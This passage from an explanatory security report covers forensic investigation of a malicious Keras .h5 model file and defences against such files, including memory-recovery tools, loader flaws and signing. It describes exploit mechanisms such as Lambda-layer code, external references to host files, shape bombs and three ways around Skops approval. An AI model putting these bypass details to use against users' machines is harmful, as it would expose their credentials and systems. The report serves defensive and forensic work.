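In this case, loading the model on the isolated machine would reveal little more. Without a network connection, the function could not get its key and would probably fail. Connecting the machine to the internet could alert the attacker, who might send a harmless key or none at all.

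Some cases need a test run, for example when the decoded function is too heavily disguised to understand. Baggili and Behzadan (2019), in *Founding The Domain of AI Forensics*, suggest recreating the original conditions in a simulation or controlled environment and watching how the model behaves. For an .h5 file, this means using the same versions of Python and Keras as the victim. The investigator should first record all static results, then load a fresh copy on a machine that can be erased afterwards. A model that does nothing suspicious during the test may still be malicious.

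### Accounting for every byte

The sizes of the objects should account for the file's length. In h5py, `dataset.id.get_storage_size()` returns the space that a dataset occupies on disk, as Collette (2010) shows in *Deleting and file size*. In his example, it returns 40,000 bytes for an array of 10,000 four-byte numbers.

For the rest of the file, the investigator can use h5stat. The HDF Group's *The HDF5 h5stat Tool* (2025) lists a `--summary` option for the file's overall use of space and a `--freespace` option for free space. The leaf classifier gives this result:

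| Part of the file | Bytes |
|---|---|
| Weights (100,000 × 4) | 400,000 |
| Adam's two averages per weight | 800,000 |
| Adam's step counter | 8 |
| labels_v2 | 300,000 |
| Metadata, including model_config | 39,992 |
| Unaccounted space | 360,000 |
| **Total** | **1,900,000** |

Lambda code counts as metadata because it is stored in model_config, which is an attribute. A Lambda layer of a few kilobytes would hardly affect the total, so this calculation cannot replace reading model_config.

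The unaccounted space is nearly a fifth of the file. The HDF Group's *HDF5 File Space Management* shows how ordinary use can leave such a gap. In its example, a user adds four datasets to an empty file, which leaves 1,976 bytes unaccounted for. The user later reopens the file, adds a small dataset and deletes one that held 120,000 bytes. The file is now 130,880 bytes long, and 124,024 of those bytes, almost 95 per cent, are unaccounted for.

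The gap remains because, by default, the library doesn't keep a record of free space when it closes a file. According to The HDF Group's *File Space Management*, a program can reuse the space left by a deleted dataset while the file is open, but once the file is closed, that space stays in it unused.

Even very large gaps can be harmless. *Huge unaccounted space*, a post on the HDF Group's forum, describes a file of financial trading data that was about ten times as large as the original data. Programs that repeatedly rewrite compressed chunks can also leave a lot of abandoned space.

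Keras rarely leaves such gaps, however, so the 360,000 bytes suggest that someone edited the file with another program after Keras saved it. An investigator can't tell from the gap who did so or why, because a developer who stored some measurements next to the model and later removed them would leave the same kind of gap.

To learn more, the investigator has to read the unused bytes, which requires a map listing the start and length of every structure in file order. For a dataset stored in one continuous run, h5py gives the start with `dataset.id.get_offset()`. The map is also safer than a total of the structures' sizes, because an attacker could edit the headers so that two datasets refer to the same bytes. A total would count those bytes twice and make a gap look smaller than it is.

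The map shows that the largest gap is 358,000 bytes long and contains the ZIP archive. The most likely explanation is that someone stored the archive as a dataset, deleted it, and added the encrypted labels_v2 in a later session. The archive is valuable evidence, but it doesn't prove that labels_v2 contains the same program.

The HDF Group's h5repack would have removed this evidence, because it shrinks a file by copying its objects to a new file and leaving out the unused space.

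Even if the remainder had been zero, data could still have been hidden in the weights or in Adam's averages, because the table counts those bytes as part of the model.

### Comparing the file with a trusted copy

The investigator contacts the model's developer, who still has the copy she saved after training. Its hash matches the March version in the repository. Edwards and colleagues recommend that organisations prepare for such cases by keeping a read-only list of their models' hashes offline and regularly checking the models in use against it.

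The June file has a different hash, but this alone doesn't prove that anyone changed the model. HDF5 can store the same objects in many ways. In the HDF Group's example, the file with the deleted dataset is 130,880 bytes long. A file with the same remaining datasets but a different free-space setting is 128,921 bytes, and a repacked copy of the first file is 6,272 bytes. HDF5 can also record when a program created or changed an object, so saving the same weights twice may produce different bytes.

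The investigator therefore compares the contents object by object. Both files should have the same paths, and each pair of datasets should have the same number type, shape and values. It is best to compare the values as bytes, because an ordinary numerical comparison treats NaN, the marker for an invalid number, as different from itself, and treats 0 and −0 as equal although their bits differ. For model_config, the investigator compares the parsed JSON, because extra spaces or a different order of names don't change the configuration.

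| Object | March and June versions |
|---|---|
| All weights | Identical, bit for bit |
| Adam's averages and step counter | Identical, bit for bit |
| model_config | June adds one Lambda layer |
| labels_v2 | Only in June |

The identical weights rule out anyone having hidden data in them, or reordered them, between March and June. No detector of hidden data could establish this as firmly. However, any data already hidden in the developer's copy would be in both files.

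This comparison works because both files contain the same trained model. If the developer had retrained the network from a different random starting point, nearly all the weights would differ, and the investigator could compare only the structure and settings. Without the developer's confirmation, a copy from the same repository account would be much weaker evidence, because an attacker who controlled the account could have replaced both versions.

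### Four separate conclusions

The statement that the model "infected the laptop" combines four claims that each need their own evidence: the file contains code, the code could do harm, it ran on the laptop, and somebody intended the harm.

**Presence** is the easiest to establish. The investigator can write, "The file contains an additional dataset and a Lambda layer with Python bytecode, neither of which is in the developer's copy." The file and the comparison are enough to support this, and another examiner can check both.

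**Capability** depends on the computer as well as the file. The disk image shows that the laptop had Keras 3.11.2, which ignored safe_mode for .h5 files, and a Python version that matches the bytecode. With Keras 3.11.3 and the default settings, loading should have stopped with an error. The investigator could write, "On this laptop, loading the model could run a function that downloads a key, decrypts the additional dataset and runs the result. The contents of that dataset are unknown." It would be wrong to write that the file could steal passwords, because the password stealer is in a deleted part of the file that the function doesn't read.

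Proving **execution** requires evidence from the laptop or the network. Baggili and Behzadan list file-system logs, login records and records of resource use among the possible sources. In this case, the laptop's security software recorded that Python opened the model at 14:07:29 and that the same process contacted the web address two seconds later. The investigator also checks that the laptop's clock agrees with the firewall's, since a difference of a few minutes could make unrelated events look connected.

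These records are strong evidence that the Lambda function ran. They don't show that the decrypted program ran, because the server may not have sent a working key. New files, new processes or further connections would help settle this, but a program running inside Python might leave none of them. The report should state that the function very probably ran and that the investigator could not determine whether the decrypted program did.

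**Intent** is the hardest to prove. Edwards and colleagues recommend considering innocent explanations alongside malicious ones, and acknowledge that methods for establishing the intent behind a model still need to be developed. An encrypted dataset could in principle be part of a clumsy licensing system that sends keys to paying customers. The deleted password stealer and the upload note, which mentions only preprocessing, make that hard to believe.

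Even if the June version is clearly malicious, the investigator doesn't know who made it. The developer says she didn't upload it, and somebody may have stolen her password. The name in an upload history may be whatever the uploader typed, and only the hosting company's login records could connect the upload to a particular session. The investigator can report, without accusing her, that the file appears designed to run hidden code and was uploaded from her account.

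In his account of the Hugging Face attack, Heber similarly distinguishes reading files through HDF5 from running code. Reporting both as "HDF5 was hacked" would have led people to look for the wrong fix.

### AI forensics and the testing of methods

Baggili and Behzadan proposed AI forensics as a branch of digital forensics in 2019. They defined it as the scientific and legal methods for extracting, collecting, analysing and reporting digital evidence about failures in AI systems. They divided the field by where the evidence is found: the training process, the underlying hardware and software, the application around the model, and the model itself. The leaf case uses evidence from all of these except the training process.

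*Towards AI forensics* (Schneider and Breitinger, 2023) starts from an accident or injury instead of a suspicious file, and examines how to determine whether an AI system caused it. The question in the leaf case is narrower, because the investigator doesn't need to explain any of the network's predictions.

Baggili and Behzadan also describe four questions that US courts have used since 1993 to assess scientific evidence. Can people test the method, and have they done so? Does it have a known error rate? Have researchers published it after peer review? Do specialists generally accept it? The steps in the leaf case would get very different answers:

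| Step | Support for it |
|---|---|
| Hashing, custody records and working copies | Ordinary digital-forensic practice, not specific to models |
| Reading the raw bytes | The HDF Group documents the format and provides tools, but they have no published error rate for model files |
| Flagging an unknown object in the root group | *Decoding HDF5* detected five injections out of five but tested no clean files |
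| Decoding Lambda code | Researchers have used it on real models, but haven't measured how often it misses malicious code |
| Accounting for every byte | Follows from the documented format; *Decoding HDF5* measured total file sizes but not unaccounted space |
| Comparing objects with a trusted copy | Ordinary practice, and exact for values that both files contain |

Nobody appears to have tested the whole sequence on a collection of clean and malicious .h5 files, but individual observations can still be reliable. For example, a court can check that two arrays are identical without knowing an error rate for the entire procedure. Claims about what is normal, such as that Keras files rarely have large gaps, are weaker. To support the claim about gaps, the investigator could save the developer's model several times with the same software and measure the unaccounted space in each file.

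### Recovering a model from memory

If the company had not restarted the laptop, the investigator could have copied its memory. An ordinary search of that copy might have found the decryption key or the decrypted program. The investigator might also have recovered the model itself, which is useful when the file is missing or encrypted, or when the model has continued training since someone loaded it.

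*AI Psychiatry* (Oygenblik, Yagemann et al., 2024) describes AiP, a tool that recovers a model from a computer's memory. AiP searches the main memory for the Python object that represents the model, follows its references to the layers, and finds the weights, which are often in the graphics processor's separate memory. It then rebuilds the model in a new process on the investigator's computer.

The researchers tested five types of network in three versions each of TensorFlow and PyTorch. AiP recovered all 30 models, and each rebuilt model had the same accuracy as the original. Recovering the TensorFlow models took between 17 minutes and almost six hours.

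They also tested whether recovering a model's weights helps an investigation. They gradually trained backdoors into traffic-sign classifiers, so that the classifiers responded to a secret visual pattern. A test limited to the classifiers' outputs found none of the backdoors, while one that could examine the recovered weights found all of them. The second test also raised four false alarms, two about stop signs and two about the category for image backgrounds.

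AiP would have been only partly useful in the leaf case. It recovers the network that Keras built, and Keras never loads labels_v2 into that network. It also doesn't recover a model's custom code, such as the function in a Lambda layer. The tests used TensorFlow 2.2 to 2.4, so AiP would probably need additional descriptions of how newer versions arrange their data in memory.

A later tool, ZEN, recovers the code too. *Achieving Zen* (Oygenblik, Dermendzhiev and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates it on a model from a drone. ZEN found 59,054 functions in the system's memory and narrowed them down to 342 that belonged to the model. It then compared the model with a library of public ones and identified it as a modified version of YOLOv5, a network that detects objects in images. The differences included nine new classes and three changed functions. This is like comparing the leaf classifier with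 the developer's copy, except that ZEN finds the closest known model itself.

ZEN identified the correct base model for all 21 models in its evaluation, including the language model Llama 3. Like AiP, it needs a complete and unaltered copy of the computer's memory, and hardware that encrypts memory can prevent investigators from getting one. Someone also has to make the copy while the model is still in memory, so a company that suspects a model should disconnect the computer from the network but leave it running until an investigator arrives.

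## What reduces the risk before a model file is opened?

In the leaf case, the company called an investigator after an employee had loaded the model. Several measures could have protected the laptop earlier. Each stops only some attacks, and people tend to overestimate the protection they already have.

Digregorio's group tested Hugging Face's scanners for *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, a study accepted by the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. For the same study, the group also examined the loading software and asked users how safe they felt.

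### Six flaws and a survey

One study covered five popular frameworks (TensorFlow, Keras, PyTorch, scikit-learn and XGBoost) and five model-sharing hubs (Hugging Face, Kaggle Models, TensorFlow Hub, Keras Hub and PyTorch Hub). Of the hubs, only Hugging Face documented any scanning of uploads. PyTorch Hub downloads Python code from a repository and runs it without an automated check.

The .keras archive with safe_mode and Skops, a format for scikit-learn models, were both advertised as secure ways to restore a complete model. Researchers studied the source code of both and found six previously unknown flaws, three in each project, that let a model file run an attacker's code. Keras allowed unrestricted imports, let a file turn safe mode off, and ignored the safe mode setting when loading .h5 files.

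Skops asks users to approve any type of object that it doesn't already trust. The researchers got around this in three ways:

- A file asked for approval of a harmless type, such as an integer, then followed a chain of attributes to Python's built-in functions, one of which runs text as code.
- The name that the user approved could differ from the function that ran. For example, "sklearn.SGDRegressor.call" looks like part of a scikit-learn model, but Skops ran `operator.call`, which can call any function.
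- A Skops tool for writing model descriptions silently switched to a pickle-based loader if the model file wasn't a ZIP archive.

Skops 0.12.0 fixed the first two flaws and 0.13.0 fixed the third.

The researchers recruited 62 people for the survey through social media and direct contact, and analysed the answers of the 53 who had loaded or shared models. Nine of these were cybersecurity specialists. Participants rated how comfortable they would feel running four short scripts. Two used Keras, one with safe_mode off and one with it on. The other two used PyTorch, one with weights_only off and one with it on. When weights_only is on, PyTorch loads only arrays and simple values, so the user has to supply the model's code separately.

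| Setting | Average comfort, out of 10 | Worried about code execution |
|---|---|---|
| Keras, safe_mode off | 4.5 | 44 of 53 |
| Keras, safe_mode on | 7.8 | 8 of 53 |
| PyTorch, weights_only off | 5.9 | 28 of 53 |
| PyTorch, weights_only on | 7.0 | 13 of 53 |

Some of the extra comfort is justified, because safe_mode does block ordinary Lambda code in .keras files. Participants also saw both versions of each script and may have guessed that "on" was the better answer. Even so, 40 of the 44 people who weren't security specialists weren't worried about code execution with safe_mode on, even though the researchers had just found three ways around it. Similarly, 39 of the 53 participants said a hub with scanners would make them more comfortable.

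After these reports, Google's security team declined to fix the .h5 flaw and told the researchers that it "won't treat Keras safe_mode as a security boundary". The Keras developers disagreed and fixed the flaw.

### Can a file format make a model safe?

The researchers argue that no file format can guarantee safety by itself. Keras and Skops both use JSON, which looks like harmless data, to choose classes and functions, so the user's safety depends on the loader's checks. A format that can describe more kinds of model also gives an attacker more to exploit.

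The researchers regard HDF5 weights-only files as relatively secure because they contain no layer descriptions or function names. Yet external storage let private data be read through such a file, and a shape bomb could exhaust the computer's memory. The study covers only attacks that run code, but its argument also applies to attacks such as these that don't run code.

The choice of format still matters a great deal. ONNX limits a model to a fixed set of operators, and XGBoost's JSON format describes only one family of models, which the library can already build. A loader for either format has fewer dangerous operations to block, though the user still relies on it to handle the permitted ones correctly. The researchers accept that ONNX reduces the risk in this way, but note that many models don't fit its operators and that it is less suitable for further training.

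### Updating Keras and HDF5

Updating Keras blocks known attacks that use embedded code, external references and shape bombs, while updating the HDF5 library fixes known memory errors. Users need both updates, but neither reveals hidden data or stops unreported attacks.

The latest Keras fixes are in version 3.15.0, but that version has a pickle flaw, so a later release is safer. The records of the main .h5 flaws list no fixed version of tf-keras, so updating it may not help.

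Some fixes are released without a CVE, so a user who updates only when one appears can miss them. In January 2025, for example, the Keras developers stopped the program from accepting pickle data in .npz files, a rarely used alternative to HDF5 for storing weights. Someone had reported the problem almost a year earlier through huntr, which apparently rejected the report.

The HDF Group recommends using the latest HDF5 version and has published test files and scripts that reproduce past flaws. When a Linux distribution has added fixes to an old version, an administrator can use these to test the installed copy on an isolated machine instead of guessing from its version number. The HDF Group is also introducing software bills of materials, which are machine-readable lists of a program's components. If h5py's packagers published them too, a vulnerability scanner could detect the HDF5 library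 inside h5py. Heber and Pourmal found in August 2026 that these lists were not yet a routine part of every HDF5 release.

Many people don't update. Digregorio's group counted downloads for the three weeks after Keras 3.9.0 came out in March 2025 with an important security fix. The new version was downloaded most, but two versions from 2023 came next, with 1.1 million and 900,000 downloads. These figures show that a lot of software was still installing old versions, but not how many people were using them, because automated systems account for many package downloads.

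### Loading only the weights

A user can avoid the file's description of the model by building the layers from trusted code and copying in only the weights. For the small network that huntr described, the code would be:

```
model = keras.Sequential([
    keras.Input((10,)),
    keras.layers.Dense(64, name="hidden_layer"),
    keras.layers.Dense(1, name="output_layer"),
])
model.load_weights("small_network.h5")
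```

If small_network.h5 is a legacy file that contains a whole model, `load_weights` reads the model_weights group and ignores model_config, so it never loads a Lambda layer from the file. This also stops attacks that use Keras's own functions or an external SavedModel, since the file no longer determines which layers are created.

The method protects only users who get the architecture from a source they trust. A Python script from the same download page could contain the same attack in plainer form. Passing the file's JSON to `model_from_json` would also remove the protection, because Keras would build whatever layers the attacker described.

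External references, oversized arrays and malformed structures remain dangerous with this method, and data hidden in the weights is carried over with the weights. Anyone using it should first check the headers for references and implausible shapes.

### Converting to safetensors

Safetensors, a format that Hugging Face developed, has no way to express most of these attacks. A file begins with an eight-byte number giving the length of a JSON header. The header gives each array's name, number type, shape and position, and the numbers follow. The small network's header would look like this:

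```
{
 "hidden_layer/kernel": {"dtype": "F32", "shape": [10, 64],
                         "data_offsets": [0, 2560]},
 "hidden_layer/bias":   {"dtype": "F32", "shape": [64],
                         "data_offsets": [2560, 2816]},
 "output_layer/kernel": {"dtype": "F32", "shape": [64, 1],
                         "data_offsets": [2816, 3072]},
 "output_layer/bias":   {"dtype": "F32", "shape": [1],
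                         "data_offsets": [3072, 3076]}
}
```

The header has no field for a function, a link or the path of another file. A shape bomb also fails, because the loader checks each shape against the number of bytes set aside for it.

Conversion doesn't make the original file safe to open, because the conversion program has to read the HDF5 file first and a malformed structure could exploit a flaw in it. If the program follows an external reference to private data, it will copy that data into the new file as ordinary weights. The header checks should therefore come first, and the conversion should run in a sandbox. A program that copies only the expected arrays omits extra datasets but preserves anything hidden in the weights. Safetensors also allows free text in its header, which can hold hidden data.

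The user still needs trusted code for the architecture, because safetensors stores only arrays. Using a converted file with that code removes more of the risk than any other measure here, but it requires some programming for each model.

Safetensors' general adoption is better documented than its use with Keras. Hugging Face's Transformers library, widely used for language models, has saved models in this format by default since late 2023. Digregorio's group calls safetensors popular but did not test it, because none of the five frameworks recommended it in their official documentation. Keras's documented method for saving weights uses HDF5, so Keras users normally have to choose safetensors deliberately.

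### Loading in a sandbox

A sandbox limits the damage when an attack works. Like the investigator's machine in the leaf case, it should have no secrets and no network connection. It also needs a fixed memory limit. With Docker, a common program for running software in isolated containers, the command could be:

```
docker run --rm --network none --memory 4g --read-only \
    -v "$PWD/model.h5:/in/model.h5:ro" \
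    keras-sandbox python /app/check.py
```

Here, keras-sandbox is an image the user has already prepared. Embedded code could run inside the container but could not contact a server. An external reference to /etc/passwd would return only the container's own list of accounts, and a shape bomb would crash the container's program instead of the whole computer. Docker doesn't pass on the host's environment variables by default, so the reference that exposed Hugging Face's credentials would return nothing useful.

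A container shares the host's kernel, so an attacker who exploits a kernel flaw may escape the container. A virtual machine gives stronger separation for files already under suspicion.

Heber and Pourmal also recommend settings that work with existing HDF5 versions. For example, setting the environment variable HDF5_PLUGIN_PRELOAD to `::` stops the library from loading plugins. Another variable, HDF5_EXTFILE_PREFIX, controls where the library looks for external data. This setting is weak protection by itself because it normally applies only to relative paths, and an attacker can give a full path such as /proc/self/environ.

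Testing a model file in a sandbox doesn't remove malicious code from it. If someone then loads the file on an ordinary laptop, any attack that didn't trigger during the test can still run.

### Scanning on upload

A hub can scan a model once and warn everyone who might download it. Scanning works best against known attacks that people copy and upload again. The scanner tests showed that it is much less reliable against new attacks. Few tests have used HDF5 files.

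Hugging Face's safety labels can also be misleading. The site shows the most severe result from its scanners, which helps when only one of them detects an attack. But when Digregorio's group uploaded two malicious Skops files, the site labelled both "Safe", although none of its scanners supported the format. In another test, the researchers uploaded the same malicious pickle file under several names. The pickle scanner flagged it when the name ended in .h5 or .pkl, but reported "not a pickle" when it ended in .keras or .json. A warning is a reason not to open a file, but a "Safe" label is only weak evidence that the file is harmless.

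### Signing a model

Hubs have often done little to verify where a model came from, according to earlier research that *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* summarises. Cryptographic signatures can help with this. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group that works on the security of open-source software, has a project for signing models. It works as follows:

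1. The developer runs the signing tool on the finished model. The tool calculates a hash of every file and puts the names and hashes in a list, called a manifest.
2. The tool signs the manifest with a private key. The developer can keep a permanent key or use Sigstore, a free signing service. With Sigstore, the developer logs in to an existing account, such as an email account, and receives a certificate that links a temporary key to that account for a few minutes. A public log records the signature.
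3. The developer publishes the signature next to the model.
4. The recipient tells the tool whose signature to expect. The tool checks that the signature is valid and belongs to that person, then recalculates the hashes and compares them with the manifest.

If the model has changed since step 1, verification fails. The expected identity in step 4 has to come from a source other than the download page, because an attacker who controls the page could put their own name there.

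If the developer in the leaf case had signed her March version, a company could have insisted on her signature and rejected the June file. An attacker who had stolen only her repository password could have uploaded that file but not signed it in her name. The signature would not have helped if the attacker had also taken over her signing account.

A valid signature shows who signed a file and that it hasn't changed since, but not that it is harmless. An attacker can sign a malicious model in their own name, and an honest developer can sign one that was already infected. Like a plain hash, the signature doesn't cover data that an HDF5 file reads from other files.

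The signature checks in HDF5 2.2.0 apply to plugins and do not verify downloaded .h5 files. The HDF Group's *Release of HDF5 2.2.0 and Two August Events (Newsletter #210)* (2026) describes h5sign, which developers use to sign plugins, and a way for administrators to revoke signatures.

### Changes proposed for the HDF5 library

Users have to work around HDF5's weaknesses partly because the library has no setting for untrusted files. Heber and Pourmal propose three changes that would move more of the protection into the library.

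The first measure is to separate decoding from object construction, so that the library checks numbers from the file before using them. The library would first copy the file's values into an inert temporary form. It would then check each record by itself, the records of each object together, and finally the links between objects. It would build the objects that the rest of the library uses only after these checks. Opening external files and loading plugins would need separate permission, so a well-formed request for a private file would not be enough to open it.

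Checking each record in a file separately can miss contradictions between records. In a file from 2026, PureHDF, an independent program for writing HDF5 files, recorded the size of each number as eight bytes in one place and four in another. Either value could be correct on its own, so finding the contradiction required comparing them. Older HDF5 versions accepted the file, but version 2.0 rejected it.

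The second proposal is format-aware fuzzing. Fuzzing means running a program on many altered files to find those that make it fail. Random changes often damage a signature or checksum, so the library rejects the file before running the code that most needs testing. A format-aware fuzzer can instead change one array dimension, correct the checksum and leave everything else valid. Heber and Pourmal want these tests to run every night, with a 72-hour run on changed parsing code before each release. They also want each known malicious file tested with assertions on and off, because some released versions lack checks that are active when developers test.

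The third is a choice of security profile when a program opens a file. There would be four:

- **legacy**, for compatibility with old files
- **trusted-fast**, for files from a known source
- **untrusted-strict**, for files from strangers
- **forensic**, for examination

The profile would control external files and plugins, and limit the memory a file could make the library request. Under untrusted-strict, the library should refuse the external references used against Keras and Hugging Face, and stop a shape bomb before it exhausts memory. The forensic profile would warn about ambiguous structures but reject clearly invalid ones, so an examiner would need a tool like SHAPE5 to read a badly malformed file.

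None of the three was in place when the audit came out on 31 August 2026. The audit lists all its remedies as proposed, with no implementation verified. Developers had already added some individual checks to HDF5, and a separate project, H5Lens, had working prototypes of the four profiles. But the HDF5 developers can't simply copy H5Lens's code, because its licence, the GPL, requires derived software to carry the same terms, and HDF5's licence is more permissive.

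The audit's plan allows three to twelve months after adoption for the new decoding design and the fuzzing. Even if the HDF Group had adopted the plan on the day of publication, this work could have continued until August 2027.

### Measures and attacks

The table compares the measures for a malicious HDF5 model. "Known flaws" means the measure stops only attacks that use flaws developers have already fixed. The safetensors row describes the file after a safe conversion, and the last row describes a proposal.

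| Measure | Embedded code | External references | Oversized arrays | Malformed structure | Hidden data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update Keras | Known flaws | Known flaws | Known flaws | No | No |
| Update HDF5 | No | No | No | Known flaws | No |
| Trusted architecture, weights only | Stops code in the model file | No | Stops oversized layers, but not oversized weight arrays | No | No |
| Trusted architecture, weights in safetensors | Stops code in the model file | Stops | Stops | Avoids HDF5 flaws | Removes extra datasets, but not data in the weights |
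| Sandbox without secrets | Limits the damage | Leaves nothing valuable to read | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | No |
| Scanning on upload | Finds some known attacks | Little tested | Little tested | Little tested | Little tested |
| Signature from a trusted developer | Detects later additions | Detects later additions, but not changes to the outside file | Detects later additions | Detects later changes | Detects later additions |
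| untrusted-strict profile in HDF5 | No | Would refuse | Would limit | Would reject more files | No |
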